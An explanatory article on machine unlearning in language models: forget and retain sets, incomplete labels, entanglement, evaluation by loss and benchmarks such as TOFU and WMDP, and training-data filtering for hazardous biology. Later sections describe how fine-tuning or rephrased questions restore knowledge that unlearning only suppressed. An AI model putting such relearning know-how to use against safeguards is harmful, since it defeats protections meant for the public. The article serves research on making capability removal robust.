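# Removing a capability from a language model when only some of the data is labelled

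## What it means to forget some data and keep the rest

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to undo the effect of chosen training data on a model. It first developed to address privacy. European data protection law lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and researchers wanted to know what a company should do if it had already trained a model on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts how, with generative models, people began to propose unlearning for copyright and safety as well. For safety, the goal is a model that is good at most things but bad at a chosen dangerous one, such as virology or writing software exploits.

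A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss: take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, flip the sign, and average over the text,

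$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of one half, and about 10.8 if the model spreads its probability equally over 50,000 tokens. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero.

The forget set is the data that would give the model knowledge or a capability it should lack, and the retain set is the data on which it should still perform well. The forget loss and retain loss are the model's average losses on held-out text of each kind. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, built a small version of the problem from children's stories. Their forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland (a fifth of the data), and their retain set was the rest. They wanted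 a low retain loss and a high forget loss that would stay high even after someone fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on forget stories, since anyone with the weights can do that.

### The model that never saw the forget data

The target for the forget loss is the loss that a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set would have on the forget set. Researchers call this model the retrained model or the oracle, though "never-trained reference model" is perhaps the plainest name. A high loss means bad prediction, and the target is lower than the highest loss possible because the reference model can still predict some of the forget set. A model that has never seen a biology article has still learned English, and biology articles are full of ordinary grammar, place names, dates, and facts that also appear in articles about farming.

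Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the rest. Training involves chance, so it yields a distribution over models. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as models trained on R alone, and approximate if the two distributions are within some tolerance of each other. The definition allows many measures of distance, on parameters or outputs, but the baseline is always training on R.

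A forget loss far above the reference is a sign that something other than forgetting has happened. A model can make its forget loss arbitrarily high by assigning nearly all its probability to one nonsense word whenever the text is about biology, and may still retain every biological fact. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) stop their unlearning runs once the forget loss passes that of a model trained without the biology articles, plus a small buffer. They treat any further rise as damage to the model.

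Unlearning too aggressively can even reveal which material the model was meant to forget. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with three groups of questions about made-up authors: some to forget, some to keep, and some the model had never been trained on. At first, all three groups had similar internal representations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its prediction. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the forget data, moved the representations of the questions to forget far from those of the other two groups, which stayed close together. If the model had really lost the material, its representations of those questions should have resembled those of the questions it had never been trained on.

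Producing the reference takes a lot of compute because it means training a large model again. Yoon and colleagues accept a proxy, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the forget data came in, as long as the researcher declares it. Copying the reference's outputs also does not copy its resistance to further training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model never trained on the forget data, but it still relearned that data much faster. The comparison therefore has to include both the initial forget loss and how quickly it falls under fine-tuning.

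### Deleting records and removing a capability

For a privacy request, the forget set is a list of specific documents about one person. No such list exists for removing virology, so someone has to decide what counts as virology. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, where a developer might block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset and use other terms for everything else, though they grant that the wider usage is already common.

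Removing the influence of particular data and removing a capability are different jobs, and a developer can do either without doing the other. Suppose a developer has trained a model on another model's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now undo their influence (the example is from Yoon and colleagues). If the model refuses the questions in those traces but keeps the general skill in mathematics that it got from them, the deletion has failed. Conversely, retraining without one paper on the design of viruses fully satisfies a request to delete that paper, but it may leave the capability almost untouched because the model can learn the same thing from other papers. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining from scratch, in quotation marks for this reason. Deletion removes discrete pieces of data before training, whereas a model can learn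 how to synthesise a toxic molecule from patterns across many texts.

For capability removal, the forget set has to mean all the data that teach the capability, whether or not anyone has found them, and the reference model is one trained without any of them. Lee and colleagues define their oracle in much this way, as a model trained after a perfect filter has removed everything directly related to the capability. The examples that an unlearning method receives are then only a sample of what the model should be unable to do, and they need not come from its training data.

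### Suppression and removal

Removing a capability leaves the model without it, whereas suppressing it only hides what is still in the weights. Cloud and colleagues likewise distinguish models that lack the internal mechanisms for a task from models that merely perform poorly on it. Both kinds of model can have the same forget loss, but a relearning test tends to separate them. The tester fine-tunes the model on some forget data and measures how fast the capability comes back.

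The intent behind a method is a poor guide to whether it removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Ren and colleagues sort methods by that intent. They class gradient ascent as meant for removal, but conclude from the published attacks on it that in practice it mostly suppresses knowledge. They know of no theory that guarantees removal from a large language model.

Whether suppression is enough depends largely on who can access the weights. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ranks three levels: behavioural suppression, partial weakening of the knowledge inside the model, and true forgetting, where the model behaves like one that never had the forget set. According to the survey, behavioural suppression holds against people who can only send prompts under standard conditions, but only true forgetting holds against people who have the weights. Ren and colleagues think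 suppression is enough for many commercial products. It seems unlikely to be enough for a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

### Which data carry a label

All of this assumes that someone can identify the forget data, but usually nobody can. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that a model stop reproducing a song. The person making the request doesn't know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates, in a corpus of perhaps a trillion tokens, enable the model to reproduce it.

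*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) divides the training data into three parts. Labelled forget data are the texts that a classifier, a program that sorts texts by topic, confidently marks as forget. Labelled retain data are the texts it confidently marks as harmless. The rest is unlabelled and contains both kinds of text. In the paper's experiment on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set, about 87 per cent of the training data was unlabelled.

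The labelled fraction is the share of all forget data that someone has identified. The rest, which can be a large amount, goes into training as ordinary data. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, a labelled fraction of 80 per cent still left 144 million Spanish tokens in the ordinary data.

Labels can run short in several ways, and a method that copes with one may fail at another.

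Sometimes the developer has few labelled examples. Lee and colleagues work with a labelled set that is less than 0.01 per cent of the size of the pretraining data, which is enough to show a model what to stop doing but far too little to clean a corpus. The examples may also be incomplete. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) points to WMDP, a standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge, which supplies only fragments of each biosecurity article for unlearning.

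The problem is easier when a random fraction of the labels is missing. Cloud and colleagues simulated this by hiding the labels of some forest stories and treating those stories as retain data. The labelled stories are representative of the unlabelled ones, so what a method learns about them should also apply to the forest stories whose labels were hidden.

Missing whole kinds of content is worse. Shilov and colleagues label Wikipedia article by article, so a page about a disease, filed under medicine, can carry a good deal of biology into the ordinary data. Cloud and colleagues used 20 tokens, including "DNA", "virus" and "vaccine" in various spellings, as their only labels for all of virology. The effect also depends on what the missed items have in common with the labelled ones. Stories in the same language are much alike, but each fact about a person may be a kind of its own. In *Confess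 What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about fictitious authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget half of the facts it had learned about 20 of them. The model's probability for the right answer fell from above 0.99 to 0.31 on those facts. It fell to 0.62 on the other facts about the same authors and to 0.66 on facts about the other authors, so the omitted facts suffered little more than the general damage to the model.

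Finally, labels can be wrong, a problem called label noise. A false negative is forget data mistaken for harmless data, and a false positive is harmless data marked as forget data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology, built by other researchers, that catches 98 per cent of the hazardous material. Only 44 per cent of what it flags is actually hazardous, and using it as a filter removes more than 8 per cent of the training data. Where a method treats unlabelled text as ordinary text, a false negative has the same effect as a missing label. A forget document among the *labelled* retain data can do more harm, because some methods deliberately use that data to train the part of the network that will be kept.

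An over-broad forget request also does harm. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with a forget request that included extra questions about facts the model had never learned. The probability of the right answer for the untouched authors then ended at 0.41 instead of 0.66.

### Knowledge that serves both sets

Even with perfect labels, forgetting some data and keeping the rest is difficult when the forget set and the retain set are entangled, meaning that both rely on the same knowledge or the same parts of the network. For example, Cloud and colleagues note that ordinary biology includes much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon.

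Forgetting some data makes a model somewhat worse on related data it is meant to retain. Suppose a passage in a medical article is predictable only to a model that has learned how viruses mutate. Learning this also makes passages in the forget set that depend on the same fact easier to predict, while not learning it makes the model worse on the medical article. No training method avoids this trade-off, and it also affects the reference model that never trained on the forget set. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model without the biology articles, its loss on medicine, chemistry and environment articles was higher than that of a model trained on everything.

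Actual methods do more damage than that minimum. In *TOFU* (2024), the benchmark that introduced the fictitious authors, unlearning some of them hurt the model's answers about the other fictitious authors most, and its answers about real authors rather less. *DUSK* (2025) tested knowledge that appears in both the forget and retain sets, and found that almost every method degraded it substantially but did much less damage to general abilities. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) divided data into forget and retain sets with low, medium and high entanglement, measured in the model's own representations, and every algorithm did worse at high entanglement than at low.

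These results vary the data or compare different kinds of text, so they cannot show how much of the damage comes from how a particular network stores its knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, using a training technique that separates biology from everything else to varying degrees. At the same rise in forget loss, the best-separated models lost about four times less on retained text than the most entangled one under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times less under a third, where the error bars overlapped. They point out that the technique may also have changed other things about the models. Still, a good part of the usual damage seems to come from how the model is organised, which developers can influence.

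How much retained performance to give up is then a choice, and many methods write it into their objective. In the notation of *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), they look for parameters θ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the first term is a penalty that shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget data, the second is the penalty for doing badly on retained data, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

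The methods fall into five families. Data filtering trains a model from scratch without the data labelled as forget. Post-hoc unlearning changes a finished model, usually by fine-tuning, so that it does badly on the forget set. Localization trains on all the data but steers what the model learns from labelled forget data into chosen parameters. The developer then deletes those parameters or sets them to zero, which is called ablation. Modular training gives each domain, source or cluster of documents its own part of the network, so that the developer can leave a part out. Distillation trains a new or partly scrambled model to copy the outputs of a model that has already been through post-hoc unlearning.

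## How forgetting and retention are measured

The simplest score for forgetting is how much the model's loss on the forget data rises after unlearning. With methods that work during training, there is no model from before unlearning to compare with, so researchers instead subtract the loss of a baseline model of the same size trained normally on all the data. Both scores measure only how much worse the model predicts the forget data, so replacing all the weights with random numbers would score very well even though it would destroy the model's other capabilities too.

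### Comparing models at equal retain loss

To tell forgetting from general damage, Shilov and colleagues plot retain loss on the horizontal axis and forget loss on the vertical axis. Each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. An untrained model starts at the top right, where both losses are high, and moves left and down as it learns. If it learns only the retain data, it moves mostly left. A fair comparison uses checkpoints with the same retain loss, and the method with the higher forget loss has forgotten more selectively.

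Comparing losses throughout training, rather than only at the end, can change how a method is judged. Shilov and colleagues tested the original form of gradient routing, the localization method of Cloud and colleagues, on English Wikipedia with biology as the forget set. Its final forget and retain losses were roughly those of a filtered model, trained without the biology articles, after only 20 per cent of that model's training. Gradient routing had a higher forget loss than the fully trained filtered model, but mostly because it had learned less of everything. The two methods had similar curves of forget loss against retain loss, and gradient routing ended at an earlier point on its curve.

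A method can also slow a model's learning and still make it forget more. In selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues' own variant, labelled forget data updates only a small set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. They used it to remove Spanish from a bilingual model, with 1 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model's final retain loss was about the same as the filtered model's at 80 per cent of training. But its forget loss was higher than the filtered model's at any given retain loss, so slower learning cannot explain the whole difference in forget loss.

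The trade-off curve between forgetting and retention depends on which text is used to measure retention. Shilov and colleagues compared a weak filter, which drops only biology articles, with a strict one, which also drops medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When retention is measured on general topics such as history and culture, the strict filter produces more forgetting. The weak filter has the better trade-off on topics close to biology, because the strict filter removed the training text on those topics. Averaging the retain loss over all topics would have hidden this difference.

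For post-hoc unlearning, the curve runs in the other direction. The finished model starts with both losses low, and unlearning raises the forget loss and usually the retain loss too. Wybitul and colleagues compared the damage to retained text at the same rise in forget loss, which amounts to reading the same kind of plot along the other axis.

### When a high loss is only a low probability

Deleting parameters can leave a model giving very small probabilities to every word typical of the forget set. For example, if deletion cuts the probability of each correct Spanish word to a thousandth of its original value, the loss on Spanish text rises by ln 1000, or about 6.9, even if the model still ranks the possible Spanish words in the right order. The model would then retain nearly all its knowledge of Spanish, and a trivial correction would restore its performance.

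Shilov and colleagues therefore apply that correction before they measure anything. A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. They add to each token's logit a constant, the logit bias, which is the same in every context:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v(x)+b_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u(x)+b_u}}.$$

Here z is the model's own score for token v after the text x, and b is the constant. There is one constant to train for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Training them can make Spanish words more frequent overall, but it cannot teach the model which Spanish word follows which. After ablation, Shilov and colleagues train the constants to minimise the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss. The heavy weight on the retain loss stops the constants from improving the Spanish predictions by worsening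 the English ones.

They calibrate the filtered models in the same way, with full access to forget data that those models never saw in training. The comparison is fair because every model gets the same correction for word frequencies. But the correction can only undo suppression that is the same in every context. If a model lowers the probability of "ribosome" only when the surrounding text is about biology, no constant can restore it there without also raising it in articles about football. A high calibrated loss is therefore better evidence of forgetting than a high raw loss, but weaker evidence than a relearning test.

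An average can also mislead because it doesn't show how the loss is spread over the tokens. If a passage has 100 tokens, each with a loss of 2.5, the average rises to 3.0 when two tokens jump to 27.5 and the rest stay the same, but also when the loss on every token rises by 0.5. Shilov and colleagues plotted the distribution of calibrated losses over individual biology tokens to see which had happened. Selective gradient masking had moderately raised the loss on many tokens without producing a long tail of extreme losses.

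Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, examined which words in a sentence account for the increase in loss. Their method, GRAM, gives each restricted domain its own small module, which the developer can switch off. With the virology module off, the loss in a sentence about herpes rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely rose on grammar and general vocabulary. A model trained without the virology data showed the same pattern.

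A model that had been through post-hoc unlearning did too, although in the same paper such models recovered the capability much more readily under fine-tuning than GRAM did. Although these were a few sentences chosen as illustrations, they suggest that per-token losses can reveal a misleading average but cannot distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it.

### Turning loss into training compute

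A rise of 0.1 in loss means little by itself. Early in training a model can shed that much in moments, and near the end it may need a large part of the whole budget. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into compute. They record how the baseline's loss on a dataset falls during training, find the training step at which the baseline had the same loss as the tested model, and divide by the baseline's full training. In symbols, the compute ratio of a model M on a dataset D is

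$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D)=\frac{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D)\big)}{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{base}},D)\big)},$$

where ℓ is a model's final loss, L(s) is the baseline's loss after s steps, and L⁻¹ turns a loss back into a number of steps.

As an illustration, suppose that the baseline's loss follows 2·s^(−0.1), where s is the fraction of training completed. It finishes at a loss of 2. A tested model with a loss of 2.144 matches the baseline at

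$$s = \left(\frac{2}{2.144}\right)^{10} \approx 0.5,$$

so a loss only 7 per cent higher is worth half the training compute. A loss of 2.35 would give a ratio of 0.2, and 2.52 a ratio of 0.1.

The ratio depends strongly on the exponent. If the baseline's loss fell as s^(−0.2) instead, the same 7 per cent would give a ratio of 0.7. A shallow curve also magnifies errors, so with an exponent of 0.1, a 1 per cent error in the loss becomes about 10 per cent in the ratio. Roland and colleagues try to limit this by measuring the baseline about 100 times during training and fitting one smooth curve, A(s + s₀)^(−α), to all their baseline runs. Its inverse at loss ℓ is (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀. They also apply this inverse to the baseline's own final loss, which makes the baseline's ratio 1 on average and cancels some of the error in the fit.

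Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 on retained data and 0 on forget data, but even a model never trained on the forget set can score well above 0. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained a reference model without the stories about a deadline or time limit, and its ratio on those stories was 0.65. GRAM's ratio was 0.61, slightly below the reference model's, though it would look like a failure to forget if compared only with the ideal of 0.

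For biology on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues report this measure as a compute penalty, which is 1 minus the ratio. The penalty was 95 or 96 per cent for the two filters and 99 per cent for selective gradient masking, so the ratios were about 0.05 and 0.01. To calculate the penalty, they fitted a curve through four finished models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues fitted one through a single model's training, so small differences between the two papers' figures mean little.

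A ratio above 1 on retained data does not necessarily mean that a method improves learning. Both of Shilov and colleagues' filtered models beat the baseline on general topics, with ratios of about 1.10 and 1.15, but they were also trained on more general text. They had the same training budget as the baseline, and general text replaced the data that the filter removed.

### Scores from question-and-answer benchmarks

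Loss is the natural measure for small models trained from scratch. Shilov and colleagues chose it partly because their models, with at most 254 million parameters, were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. They acknowledge that loss may not reflect what a model can do on real tasks. Most work on post-hoc unlearning starts with a larger, already trained model and evaluates it by its answers to questions.

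TOFU has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Because the fictitious authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, it takes little compute to produce a reference model that was never trained on the forget questions. TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with this reference model. For every forget question it takes a "truth ratio", which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a correct one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, then checks whether the two models' ratios differ detectably. The score is the test's p-value. A high value means that the test found no clear difference, but it doesn't prove that the models are equal, especially on the smallest task, which has only 40 questions.

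Comparing with the reference in this way penalises too much forgetting as well as too little, which simpler scores can fail to do. In *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), the score for TOFU combines the model's general usefulness with two quantities that should be low: the probability of the correct forgotten answer, and the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. The BLADE method scores at least 0.800, while the model retrained without the two authors in the smallest task scores 0.655. The retrained model is the ideal result, so this score does not measure closeness to the ideal. The retrained model scores lower because it still gives correct answers some probability and its wrong answers share ordinary words with the right ones.

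WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of expert multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent, and the target is that score rather than zero. RMU, a post-hoc method that scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text, lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent. It also lowered the score on college virology, which the benchmark counts as knowledge to keep, from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent. A score of 25 per cent shows only that the model picks the right option no more often than chance, and someone who asked the same question in another form might still get the answer.

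MUSE tests the removal of *Harry Potter* books or BBC news articles against six criteria. The model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal whether it was in the training data. The model should keep its other knowledge, and unlearning should still work with larger forget sets and over several requests in a row. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that the strongest competing method to BLADE on the news articles collapsed both when the forget set was four times larger and when four requests came one after another.

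TOFU and MUSE both score many answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order. This can rank a false answer above a correct one. If the reference answer is "The author was born in Accra", the false answer "The author was born in Lima" matches five of the six words, while the correct answer "Ghana's capital" matches none.

### How small changes to the questions undid the results

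In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would still score well after harmless changes to the questions. They used only ordinary English questions that a well-meaning user might ask, with no clever attacks or access to the weights.

One test based on TOFU puts two questions in the same prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In one example, the retrained model behaved as desired, inventing an answer to the first question and answering the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and corrupts the input when it finds one, answered both correctly. Across the whole test, the refusal-trained model and ECO did much worse on retained questions when they were paired with a forget question. Gradient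 ascent, which looked weaker on the standard benchmark, was stable.

They made an even smaller change to WMDP, replacing one *wrong* option with "SARS-CoV-2" in the general-knowledge questions that measure retention. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance, and a version with extra training against attacks fell below chance. A phrase from the forget set seems to have been enough to disrupt the model's answers, whatever the question was about.

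Thaker and colleagues also showed that a filter can score almost perfectly on TOFU without any change to the model. The filter searched for the forgotten authors' full names and replaced the model's output with a refusal whenever it found one. It scored at least 99.7 per cent on the forget questions and 100 per cent on the retained ones. On WMDP, ECO's classifier relied on the word "college" in a heading that the testing software added to every question. The word tended to appear in the headings of retained questions but not in those of hazardous ones. Without the heading, the classifier's accuracy was 37 per cent, worse than guessing between two classes.

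These results point to a flaw in the benchmarks more than in any one method. Many of the methods had learned to recognise forget questions and behave differently on them, and a test that keeps forget and retain questions separate rewards this. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent used separate forget and retain questions.

### What researchers have changed since

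*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) puts a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt, in both orders, and subtracts the average score on the forget answers from the average score on the retain answers. The result is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that cannot tell the questions apart. Of ten existing methods on TOFU, most scored near 0 and the best reached 0.28. On the largest forget set, a method that makes the model's predictions on forget data as uncertain as possible scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.70 for usefulness on single questions, but 0.04 on mixed prompts. The paper's remedy, training on mixed prompts, worked for prompts with up to eight questions, though the training prompts closely resemble the test prompts.

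*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", where TOFU's scores fall almost to zero while the model still gives the same information in other words. The paper instead uses a language model to judge the answers. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), Singh, Müller and colleagues found that such a judge agreed with human markers far better than ROUGE-L did.

Singh and colleagues also count a fact as forgotten only if the model answers wrongly every time. They ask each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other solved questions in front. This raised the measured accuracy on forget questions by up to 43 per cent for unlearned models and by 31 per cent for the original model, so part of the rise does not come from failed unlearning. With 30 tries per question, a model that guessed right 2 per cent of the time, independently on each try, would seem to remember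 45 per cent of the facts. Singh and colleagues avoid yes-or-no questions, which makes lucky guesses less likely, but a test this strict should still be run on a model never trained on the facts, to show how much of the score is luck.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the scores themselves in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 models on the TOFU facts in various forms and 30 on similar material without them, then measured how often each score ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it. ROUGE did so 79 per cent of the time and the truth ratio 95 per cent, where chance would be 50 per cent. They also checked whether each score for unlearned models stayed stable after relearning, and after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and adds no knowledge. Scores based on guessing whether a text was in the training data, the approach behind MUSE's privacy criterion,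 separated the two groups of 30 models well but were among the least stable under quantization.

Extraction strength did best overall in Dorna and colleagues' test. It measures how little of the correct answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. But the ranking may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that takes both images and text, in which two word-overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L, came first and second out of 13. Plain ROUGE had come eighth out of 12 in Dorna and colleagues' test.

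## Filtering the training data with incomplete labels

Data filtering happens before training. A classifier scores every document in the corpus for how likely it is to belong to the forget set. The developer chooses a threshold, drops every document that scores above it, and trains a model from scratch on the rest.

If the labels are perfect, filtering produces the reference model, which was never trained on the forget material, so researchers treat filtering as the standard for other methods to match. The model has no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore, so an attacker has to teach it the forget material from scratch. For a developer who was going to train a model anyway, filtering can also add little extra compute, since running the classifier can take far less than training.

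If the labels are imperfect, filtering misses some of the documents it should remove, and the model trains on them as it does on any other text. Filtering does not limit what the model learns from these documents or remove it afterwards. In corrective unlearning (repairing a model after someone finds bad data in its training set), retraining without the identified data has the same weakness. Localization methods are largely an attempt to avoid it.

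### Trading one kind of error for the other

Recall and precision describe a classifier's mistakes. Recall is the share of the forget data that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of the flagged data that is forget data.

If 1 per cent of a 1-trillion-token corpus is forget data, the corpus contains 10 billion forget tokens. A classifier with 98 per cent recall flags 9.8 billion of them and misses 0.2 billion. If 44 per cent of the tokens it flags are forget data (its precision), the filter removes 9.8 / 0.44 ≈ 22.3 billion tokens, of which about 12.5 billion are harmless.

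The filter removes only 1.3 per cent of the harmless text, but most of that text probably comes from subjects close to the forget set, and the model will do worse on those subjects. The filter also misses 0.2 billion tokens of the forget data, which is a small share but enough to fill about 2,000 books.

Lowering the threshold catches more forget data and removes more harmless text. How fast one error grows as the other shrinks depends on how well the scores separate the two kinds of text. For illustration, assume that the scores of each kind follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the curves are just far enough apart to give the figures above at the middle threshold:

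| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Harmless tokens removed | Forget tokens missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 87% | 1.3 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Middle | 98% | 44% | 12.5 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Low | 99.7% | 13% | 66 billion | 0.03 billion |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about 14 more harmless tokens for each extra forget token caught. Lowering it from middle to low removes about 300 more for each. No threshold catches every forget document without removing nearly everything else.

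### A filter for hazardous biology

The 98 and 44 per cent that Shilov and colleagues cite are measurements from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues wanted to build an open-weight model that doesn't know the biology in the WMDP benchmark. Their filter has two stages.

The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 keywords and marks it as suspicious if it contains at least two of them. To build the list, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to extract terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and check that each term was relevant by itself. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two keywords and need no further check.

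The second stage is a classifier, fine-tuned from the small language model ModernBERT, which reads the suspicious documents in chunks and flags a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, accepting many false positives to avoid false negatives. On the data for the last phase of training, this removed 4.96 per cent of documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02 per cent. Building and running the pipeline took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

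The 44 per cent precision is for the keyword list alone, and the researchers measured it on a test set in which 36 per cent of the documents were hazardous. Hazardous documents are much rarer in a real corpus, so precision would be lower there. The test figures imply that the list flagged about 69 per cent of the harmless documents. At that rate it would remove more than two thirds of a real corpus, and if 1 per cent of the documents were hazardous, its precision would be about 1.4 per cent.

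In fact, the list removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The harmless documents in the test set were unusually hard to classify, since many were general biology papers or web pages that had already matched the keywords. If 1 per cent of the real corpus is hazardous and recall is 98 per cent, a filter that removes 8.42 per cent has a precision of about 12 per cent. In the example of 1 trillion tokens, it would remove about 84 billion tokens, 74 billion of them harmless, which is six times the number calculated from the 44 per cent figure. The 1 per cent is a guess, but it is plausible because the two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents.

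The recall figure also doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages pass the filter because they use other vocabulary, which is the number that matters most for a method that depends on finding the forget data. The hazardous test documents were mostly scientific papers, plus versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The only hazardous web pages came from a sample that had already matched the keyword list, so the list could hardly miss them. Adding those pages raised the measured recall from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent, as expected if the list caught every one.

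Low precision meant that even the two-stage filter removed a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a question about protecting .NET software from reverse engineering.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were an annealing phase with more scientific text and questions and answers. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The strong filter used the keyword list alone throughout, while the weak filter used the keyword list in pretraining and both filtering stages in annealing.

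Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly from the answer options alone. The researchers therefore also report results without those 405 questions. In another version of the test, they give the model no list of options and compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately. Random guessing would score 25 per cent in every version.

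| Test (accuracy, %) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, without guessable questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When each answer is scored separately, the filtered models perform at or near chance. On multiple choice they score well above chance, even without the questions that were easiest to guess. They may have learned some of the answers from documents the filter missed, worked them out from ordinary biology, or used remaining clues in the options. Telling these explanations apart would require a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

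O'Brien and colleagues did rule out one other explanation, that filtering had left the models unaccustomed to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 more such questions, with the hazardous biology removed. Both gained only about 2 points.

General performance barely changed. The weak filter's higher average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model, because it comes mostly from one test, LAMBADA, which tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage. The researchers also tried every combination of the two filters across the two phases of training. The average of the last two WMDP scores stayed between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent, against 39.7 for the unfiltered model, so letting the classifier put some harmless documents back barely weakened the filtering. But none of these runs removed a known amount of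 labelling, so they cannot show how quickly the benefit disappears as more hazardous documents are missed.

### Fine-tuning and information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers. Some runs updated all the weights, and others updated only small added matrices. For comparison, they gave the unfiltered model a post-hoc safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, and for more than ten times as long as earlier post-hoc safeguards had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent.

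This is strong evidence of removal, but 305 million tokens are about 0.06 per cent of what each model trained on, and the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run this attack could easily run it for longer. They think collecting good data would be harder for an attacker, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

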